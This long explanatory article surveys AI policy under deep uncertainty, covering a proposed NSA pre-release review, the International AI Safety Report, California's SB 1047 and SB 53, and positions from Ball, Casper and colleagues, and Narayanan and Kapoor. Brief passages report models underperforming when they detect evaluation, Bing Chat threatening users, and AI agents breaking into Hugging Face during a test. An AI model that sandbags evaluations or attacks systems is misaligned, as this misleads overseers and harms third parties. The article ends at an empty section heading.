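# Making AI policy without knowing what AI will do

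## What officials are asked to decide, and what they do not know

AI policy is the laws, budgets and administrative rules that governments use to steer how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of the recent debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text and code, answer questions and operate software across many fields. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Experts disagree about how much the technology will change society, and how soon. Some expect it to change particular sectors, much as earlier software did. Others expect transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments have to make rules, or decide not to, before these disagreements are resolved.

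One example of the difficulty is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the United States Congress on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first release, and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

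The current arrangement is voluntary. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days. The president pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

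The case for making the review compulsory depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI proves modest, and the systems of 2030 still need a person to check most of what they do, a compulsory review would delay useful products for a month or two, tie up scarce government experts and find little. If AI proves transformative, a single release could put dangerous skills in many hands at once, and the bill's 30-day review just before release may be too short and come too late.

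Whether it is worth reviewing AI models before release depends on three quantities that nobody knows: the yearly chance that a dangerous model would reach the public without a review (p), the share of such models that the review would stop (q), and the damage one of them would do (H). The review is worth having if p × q × H is greater than its yearly cost. As an invented example, a review might cost $50 million a year and stop half of the dangerous models. If the damage is $1 billion, the review is worth having only when p is above 10%. If the damage is $100 billion, p only has to be above 0.1%. If the review instead stops one dangerous model in twenty, both thresholds rise tenfold, to 100% and 1%, so the review can never be worth its cost when the damage is $1 billion.

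### Four separate unknowns

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official account of what officials do not know. It is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments started at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Officials do not know what AI systems will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. They use four plausible scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to describe that range. If progress stalls, the systems of 2030 quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human support. If it slows, they are useful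 assistants. If it continues at its current rate, they are closer to expert collaborators, able to finish many digital tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. Even if the overall trend were steady, officials could not predict from it when a particular skill will arrive, because some skills have appeared abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step.

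Officials also do not know how quickly AI will spread into everyday use, a process called diffusion. Programmers took up AI coding assistants widely within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. Experts disagree about whether such gaps will close quickly once firms see gains, or persist because organisations and regulators take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules written for fast deployment may be premature, while rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak.

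Officials may know what a system can do and how many people use it without knowing what harm it will cause. The evidence on harm is fairly solid for AI-generated fakes and software vulnerabilities, but much thinner for dangers that depend on future capabilities, where researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Nobody can yet say whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders. The usual tests also miss some harms. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

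The last unknown is whether a given policy would work. Public debate pays it the least attention, though it may be the most important unknown for the Gottheimer bill. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how it performs afterwards. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and experimenters have seen models underperform when under evaluation. If 30 days of testing at the NSA found no problems, the model could therefore be safe, or the tests could have missed a danger. This uncertainty concerns q, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about p and H.

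These unknowns can vary independently. AI could spread slowly even if it becomes extremely capable, or spread everywhere while still mediocre. An official could also be right about the danger and still choose a policy that does nothing to reduce it.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished gambles with known odds from those without. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. An insurer can set a premium because it knows roughly how many houses will burn, even if it doesn't know which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

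Knight also saw that people put numbers on uncertain things anyway, and then treat an opinion as a frequency. AI forecasts are a good example. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Both figures may be useful, but neither is a frequency of the kind an insurer uses.

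Knight allowed a partial way out, because even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by a shared feature. The OECD's scenarios in effect attempt this with historical analogues. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery had a golden era and then slowed. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved even faster than exponentially. AI could reasonably be grouped with any of these, and each implies a different future. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on which group one chooses, and that choice can't be made statistically.

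Under deep uncertainty, which goes further than Knight's kind, decision-makers cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. In terms of the sum above, they disagree about the size of p, which harms belong in H, how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe against a delay that is certain, and whether release is even the right moment to intervene.

The philosopher Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argued that AI policy belongs in this category. She prefers the word "great" and treats "deep" and "radical" as related terms. She starts from three features of the problem: AI has no agreed definition, its applications have consequences that nobody can list in advance, and the technology moves faster than the rules. Without an agreed definition, officials are unsure where the problem begins and ends. Policy also depends on what private developers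 decide, which adds uncertainty, especially for a small country. Bun (2023), in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, a student commentary on New Zealand, notes that decisions by foreign governments and firms also shape the AI that New Zealand has to deal with.

Nordström grants that better definitions and agreements could reduce some of this uncertainty. But she holds that uncertainty about what is possible at all would remain, and that more facts would not remove it. An official who assumes that only facts are missing may therefore delay "until we know more", suffer the consequences of the delay, and still decide no better.

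Nordström's warning is useful but goes too far in places. She writes that more information will not reduce the uncertainty, yet she also allows that some of the uncertainty might diminish with time. She was also writing in 2021 about narrow AI systems in public services. Several questions about frontier models are factual. For example, a competent team can test, within the limits of testing, whether a particular model can find and exploit flaws in a particular kind of software. Her advice is compatible with such testing. She recommends against relying on postponement alone, and sees more promise in provisional decisions that officials reopen later, or in splitting a large decision into a planned sequence. One drawback of provisional rules is that people may not commit to carrying out a policy they expect to change.

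### Why the timing is hard

The classic argument against waiting to decide until officials know more is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is still easy to steer, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

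*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how society loses control of a new technology as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, until some of them have an interest in keeping it as it is. General-purpose AI also poses practical obstacles to control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. When one model underlies applications in healthcare, finance and education, repairing it after deployment disrupts all of them.

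The dilemma is worse when people can foresee less at the start, and how much they can foresee varies by technology. Nordström points out that societies can often foresee a technology's course in rough outline, and that batteries are likely to raise fewer unknowns for policy than agricultural biotechnology. Collingridge's claim is strongest where the effects depend on uses nobody has thought of yet, and a general-purpose model is close to the extreme case.

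The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A rule can be out of date on the day it takes effect, even if the people who wrote it understood the technology perfectly when they began. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They cite compute thresholds, which determine whether a rule applies based on the amount of computation used in training, as an example already under strain. Opinion can change just as fast. Their report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate since then, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months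 dismissing national security concerns about AI.

One common response is soft law, meaning codes of conduct, guidelines and other expectations that nobody can directly enforce. Its defenders like it because it is quick to revise. But the documents multiply, and officials have to keep up with them too. Nordström cites a count of 84 separate sets of AI principles or guidelines. The voluntary scheme in the June order is also quick to revise, but it can't be directly enforced either, since a developer can stay out.

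Bengio and colleagues call these difficulties the evidence dilemma. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular regulatory approach. That restraint probably helped make possible a report with advisers nominated by China, India and the European Union, among others. But Bengio and colleagues do give some advice when they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which leans against relying entirely on one forecast.

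### Who pays for each mistake

Acting too early affects developers first, through delays and compliance work that burden small firms more than large ones. Users then get good products later or never. A patient who would have benefited from an AI tool that a bad rule held back will usually not know it. Acting too early also raises fears of falling behind other countries.

When officials act too late, people who had no part in the decision bear more of the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that many AI harms fall on third parties, so developers may have too little incentive to prevent them. For example, the victim of a fake intimate image did not choose the model used to make it, and a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought an AI product.

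Developers can foresee the harm a premature rule would do and lobby against it, while future victims and future patients mostly cannot lobby. Officials should therefore expect to hear more about the harm of acting early than the harm of delay, at least until something goes wrong and the pressure shifts toward acting.

Legislators who draft AI rules are partly choosing which mistake to risk. The Gottheimer bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline for the required review, so the public, not the company, bears the risk of a slow or understaffed agency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules, has pitched a narrower power to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic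 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Such a high threshold makes needless intervention unlikely, but it also requires officials to show that a disaster is imminent, using the same imperfect tests that created the evidence dilemma.

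There are five broad positions on what governments should do in the meantime. Some people would rely on existing law and add new AI rules only once there is good evidence of harm. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect its effects to arrive gradually, as organisations learn to use it, and would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. People who take seriously the possibility that AI will be transformative want binding safeguards before any damage occurs, because proof may not arrive until it does. Another group would start building the government's ability to monitor AI and respond to it, and agree in advance what evidence would trigger stricter measures. Some analysts would look for policies that do tolerably well in several possible futures instead of trying to settle which one is coming.

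## The case for waiting until there is evidence

Advocates of waiting argue that a new AI rule costs companies and agencies money from the day it takes effect, while its benefit depends on a danger that may never appear, or may appear in a form the rule does not cover. Rules are also hard to remove once firms have hired compliance staff, agencies have built offices around enforcement, and companies that could not afford to comply are no longer there to ask for repeal. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

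Path dependence changes the calculation from the previous section. Suppose the hypothetical review, at $50 million a year, turns out to be useless. The mistake costs $50 million if legislators repeal the review after a year, and $500 million if it survives for ten. But each year without a review that works also costs p × q × H in expected damage, which is $500 million if the yearly chance of a dangerous release is 1%, a review would stop half of such releases, and a release would do $100 billion of damage. So waiting makes most sense to people who think a disaster is unlikely in the next year or two and who expect to learn a lot in that time. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information, option value.

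### Why Dean Ball opposed one California bill and supported the next

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has worked out this position in more detail than most. In 2025 he spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That September he explained his reasoning in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

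Ball observes that people in AI policy use one term for two very different things. Some mean very good versions of the large language models behind today's chatbots. Others mean future systems that could do all human cognitive work without supervision. He suspects that today's models, unlike those future systems, can't act sensibly towards a goal over long periods or learn from experience in a way that lasts. He guessed that developers would first build such future systems between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be greatly surprised if it happened much earlier, or surprised at all if it happened much later.

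Ball thinks existing laws and institutions can cope with today's kind of model after some difficult adaptation. Future systems might force governments to rethink almost every institution, but nobody yet knows what those systems will be like. For example, he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers might achieve lasting learning by giving a model an enormous working memory, or by letting its weights change continuously as it works. He thinks the two would need completely different oversight. If a model keeps changing after release, officials would learn little about it from a pre-release test like the one the Gottheimer bill requires.

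Ball also wants more confidence before recommending a public policy than before acting on a forecast in his own life, because a policy could affect millions of people and a vast amount of economic activity. This is reasonable, but government inaction also has consequences for those people, so high stakes alone do not favour waiting. Ball's argument also requires that a mistaken policy be harder to undo than the harm caused by delay. That is plausible for biased hiring software, which a later law can correct, but much less plausible for an engineered pandemic.

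Ball applied his standard to SB 1047, the frontier AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024. He already suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but he was not confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support a law. He said that models lacked "system 2 reasoning", the ability to reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack, and he publicly committed to changing his position if they acquired it. Then OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. After experimenting with it for a few weeks, Ball concluded that this was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported SB 53, the narrower bill that succeeded SB 1047.

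Few people in this debate have said in advance what would change their minds and then changed them, as Ball did. His trigger was also a capability rather than an actual or failed attack, so his version of waiting for evidence is much less demanding than it may sound. But the evidence he wanted arrived with OpenAI's preview of o1, in the same month as the first bill's veto. Newsom signed SB 53, which that evidence persuaded Ball to support, a year later. California suffered no catastrophe in between, but a trigger that gives no more warning than this would be of little use against a danger that develops in months.

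Ball's main worry about moving faster is that governments will lock in the wrong answer. He told Wiblin that legislators might guard against AI that escapes human control when the real problem turns out to be the power of a few enormous companies. He has defended openly published models as a check on that power, but he was willing to consider that they are a terrible mistake. If legislators restricted them now, they would be deciding a question he thinks nobody can answer yet.

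In the meantime Ball favours no-regret policies, which are worth adopting however AI develops. These include transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against biological and cyber attacks where specific technical fixes exist. He also wants courts to handle unpredicted harms through ordinary lawsuits. Critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs, and Ball replied that this was the right posture for now. The critics have a point about the limits of such a list, because it excludes anything that would be a mistake if AI proved modest, including expensive precautions that transformative AI might need.

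By February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball considered it a real possibility that AI systems doing AI research would lead to superintelligence within a couple of years. He still opposed mandatory safety standards "at this time", now because he doubted that officials could write standards that would improve on what the companies already did. In 2024 his reason had been that he doubted the danger was near. In the terms of the sum, his objection had moved from p, the chance of a dangerous release, to q, the share that a rule would stop. Answering an objection about q takes evidence that a particular rule works, rather than better evidence of danger, and governments get little evidence of that kind until someone tries a rule.

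Ball did want expert private bodies to check whether the companies keep their published safety promises, much as auditors check a company's accounts. He disclosed that he advises, and holds a small stake in, a startup that sells AI insurance and could benefit from such checks. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Both essays came before that job.

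### Markets and scholars

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, is closely associated with the market-first version of the position, known as permissionless innovation. On this view, people may try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show that serious harm is likely. Governments deal with problems as they appear, mostly under existing laws. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made a similar argument about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casado thinks discussion of that risk still consists largely of research questions and hypotheticals.

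The scholarly version also emphasises marginal risk. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions that might arise. In July 2025 they and three others restated the case, with more detail on what governments should do while they wait for evidence. They want officials to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also want protection for outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, because many companies' terms of service forbid such tests.

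Under permissionless innovation, evidence comes from use, when something goes wrong and somebody sues. The scholars think this is too slow and leaves too much information inside the companies, so they want governments to gather it actively. The difference matters most for rare disasters. A lawsuit can compensate the victims of a faulty product, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Ball, who favors lawsuits and insurance, told Wiblin that one could argue markets will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes.

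The scholars' case is weakest on the blueprint, which they called for but did not write. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the blueprint resembles if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated step if a stated capability or harm appears. It concluded that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should name the triggers that would make them act, and that those who refuse may simply want no rules. Ball passes that test, but Casado's published argument, as Casper and colleagues quote it, does not.

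### The objection from tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to requiring complete evidence before officials can act, because the available evidence is skewed. Some harms are easier to measure than others. A crude slur in a chatbot's answer, for example, is easy to detect and train away, while subtler bias in how the model describes different groups persists. Companies also choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

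A high bar for evidence mostly favours acting on harms that have precedents. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. An official who counted only past failures would have found none, and the record of success helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings about the tenth flight.

Industries facing regulation have exploited this. Casper and colleagues set side by side three unlabelled statements from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 2024 letter to Newsom about AI regulation by Representative Zoe Lofgren and others, and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing climate action. All three treat the evidence as too weak to justify the proposed action. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to for-profit companies that their 2024 article did not disclose, including posts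 at Meta and several AI startups. The group did list such ties when it restated the argument in 2025.

Tobacco and oil companies also said that the evidence was incomplete, but the similarity proves less than it seems to, because honest scientists say the same thing whenever it is true. Those companies already had good evidence of harm and hid it, whereas some of the evidence about AI does not exist yet. The comparison is strongest where AI companies know more than the public, for instance about how their models behave in internal tests, and the obvious remedy there is disclosure.

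That is mostly what Casper and colleagues propose. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They grant that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those produce the missing evidence. Voluntary disclosure will not produce the same evidence. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court, so a developer that investigates its own risks may be worse off than one that does not.

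Their 15 goals begin with a government institute to study AI risks and a register of frontier models. Developers would document:

- each model's intended behaviour and basic facts such as its size
- their own risk assessments
- an independent assessment
- plans to reduce risks
- monitoring after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- procedures for shutting a model down.

Regulators would see these documents in full and the public would see edited versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and have serious incidents reported promptly.

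Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Adding up their ratings gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
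| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents in the way proposed. The only goal that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all met was having a government AI institute. The American row covers only federal policy and predates SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, which both require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks. The scores also record only which rules exist, so a country could meet all 15 goals even if nobody read the thousands of pages it received.

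Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies fill in forms that regulators never meant for them. That is fair for registration, but an independent risk assessment of every frontier model takes scarce experts and a lot of time. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures on the list. That eases the concern for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but less so for a new company that has promised nothing. They also accept that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later, but say this would happen only because the information had persuaded policymakers.

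### What the California experts settled

When Newsom explained his position on SB 1047, he said that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence, but also that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then asked three academics to advise on a better approach: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their report came out in June 2025. Its lead writers included Rishi Bommasani, who had led the seventeen researchers. Li had been one of the seventeen and had opposed SB 1047. Any concession the report made to early action therefore came from people who had been arguing for caution about rules.

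*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concedes that policymaking "must often occur under uncertainty". It counts theory, modelling, simulated attacks and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. It also treats changes in the models since the veto of SB 1047 as relevant. For example, OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

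Bommasani and colleagues also use path dependence to argue against delay. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976, while the internet was still a government project with a small, trusted group of users. In 1988 a graduate student lost control of a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Officials responded to individual incidents but left the underlying design alone, so the internet still had its weaknesses when it became a commercial network. Ball fears that early rules will lock in bad assumptions, but on this account a lack of early rules can also lock in bad engineering. Which danger is greater depends on whether the law or the technology is harder to change later, and nobody has measured how hard either is to change for AI.

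Their advice is to "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so governments should draw on that knowledge, make companies publish more of it, and let outsiders check the claims. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 goals of Casper and colleagues, and with Ball's exceptions to his own rule of waiting.

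A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out these recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". When Newsom signed the law, the three academics who had led the work said it moved the state towards their principles, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the recommendations mostly mirrored SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, but lacked any serious discussion of legal liability, which that bill would have imposed on large developers for catastrophic harm.

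The two sides therefore largely agree that companies should be made to disclose more, but that was never the hardest question. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill and do not say how much evidence would justify stopping a release. A legislator who consulted them about the Gottheimer bill would find good support for having outsiders test models before release, but much less guidance on whether developers should have to follow the NSA's recommendations.

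## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

California's debate was mostly about what developers should do before they release a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think officials should pay more attention to what people and organisations do with AI afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they predicted that AI would matter about as much as electricity did, but its main effects would take decades to arrive.

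A "normal" technology can still have large effects. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan compared AI's possible scale with that of the industrial revolutions. He and Kapoor disagree with people who expect transformative AI mainly about how fast the change will happen and whether people will stay in control of it, and less about how large it will be.

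### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often lump together as "AI progress": researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use those products, and society slowly reorganizes around them. A better method doesn't remove the obstacles that slow the later steps.

People who see AI as a normal technology cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to change how they hired and trained workers.

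Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records contain that information, but it doesn't exist yet for a patient nobody has diagnosed. Safety also explains why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours. Developers could only expand road tests gradually, as the cars improved.

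None of this requires AI research to slow down. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned new readers that they might have misunderstood it. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that people shouldn't agree with them because of a weak model or disagree because of a breakthrough. They would look instead at how many hours people use AI and what they use it for. That is consistent, but it makes their view slow to test, because a few years of modest economic effects would fit both their forecast and a forecast of modest effects followed by an abrupt change.

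On safety, they doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, and think the important question is how much power people give an AI system, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. Organisations can limit that power with methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They can also try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it more responsibility.

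*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that people already trust AI with consequential work, including in the American armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. An incident in July 2026 is more awkward for them. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents ran on its own models, which it had set to refuse fewer hacking requests for an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, but these models did damage during a developer's test. The two authors could fairly call that a failure of ordinary access controls, but it still means that officials can't ignore what happens inside the laboratories.

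### Why they reject a compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work for an official who can't tell which side is right, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. People who fear a superintelligence that escapes control want only a few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them. People who mainly fear criminals, authoritarian governments and monopolies want power spread widely and many defenders to have good tools. Publishing a model's weights spreads power, but it also makes an uncontrollable system harder to contain. A partial containment policy might fail to contain anything while still reducing competition.

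Some measures, such as transparency, help in either case. A developer can also avoid part of the conflict by giving a model to defenders some weeks before releasing it to everyone else. By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a period of testing before release could help if it gave defenders more time.

### Probabilities without a basis

Another way to handle the disagreement is to multiply each outcome's probability by its value, add up the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the highest total. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has an estimate of the probability of human extinction that is reliable enough for this calculation. It goes through the ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate.

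A forecaster can estimate a probability from a reference class, a group of similar past cases like Knight's house fires. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Without a reference class, a forecaster can sometimes use a model of how the event comes about. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how frequency changes with size and extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten humanity. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

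That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower than that.

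A spread that large can reverse a decision. The hypothetical $50 million review was well worth its cost when the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster was 1%. If the chance is 0.01%, the review prevents only $5 million of expected damage a year.

Track records can't show whom to believe about events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the two answer different questions, it would take around 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% confident of showing that the other forecaster is better. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough, but no human forecaster has a record that long either.

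They also argue on political grounds that governments owe an explanation to the people they restrict, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. One reader commented on the essay to ask how, if nobody knows the risk, the pair can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader has a point. A dangerous release would also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so an appeal to freedom isn't enough by itself to settle who bears the burden of proof. But the appeal is a good reason not to base a costly law on the average answer to a survey.

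Narayanan and Kapoor still consider forecasts of nearer milestones useful, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on the economy. Those events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

### Policies for people who may be wrong

If officials have no usable probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor want them to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even when the assumptions behind them prove false. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty where they can, for example by funding research on how criminals use AI. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Yet they expect the two camps to keep their worldviews whatever the evidence shows.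 The research is therefore likely to help officials more than it reconciles the experts.

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which governments have to build before any harm occurs. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether a person or an AI system planned it. The paper sorts resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | No-regret? |
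|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, equitable labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical experts in government, research on AI risks, transparency rules, international cooperation | Yes |
| Defences that help however AI develops | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Yes |
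| Defences suited to normal AI | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | No, since they might make a superintelligent system harder to control |

Ball and Casper's group also want much of what is in the middle of this list. The no-regret label fits labour-market measures less well, because people disagree about what is fair and someone has to pay for it. The last group of measures is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments pursue these cautiously and become better prepared to change course. But they acknowledge that open models could be harmful if their own premises are false, and nobody can recall model weights once they are public.

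They would answer that restricting open models is harmful if AI is normal, because it concentrates the market. If both claims are right, no policy on open models passes their test. An official would then have to judge which future is more likely or which mistake would be worse, which is the kind of estimate the test was meant to avoid.

### The case against nonproliferation

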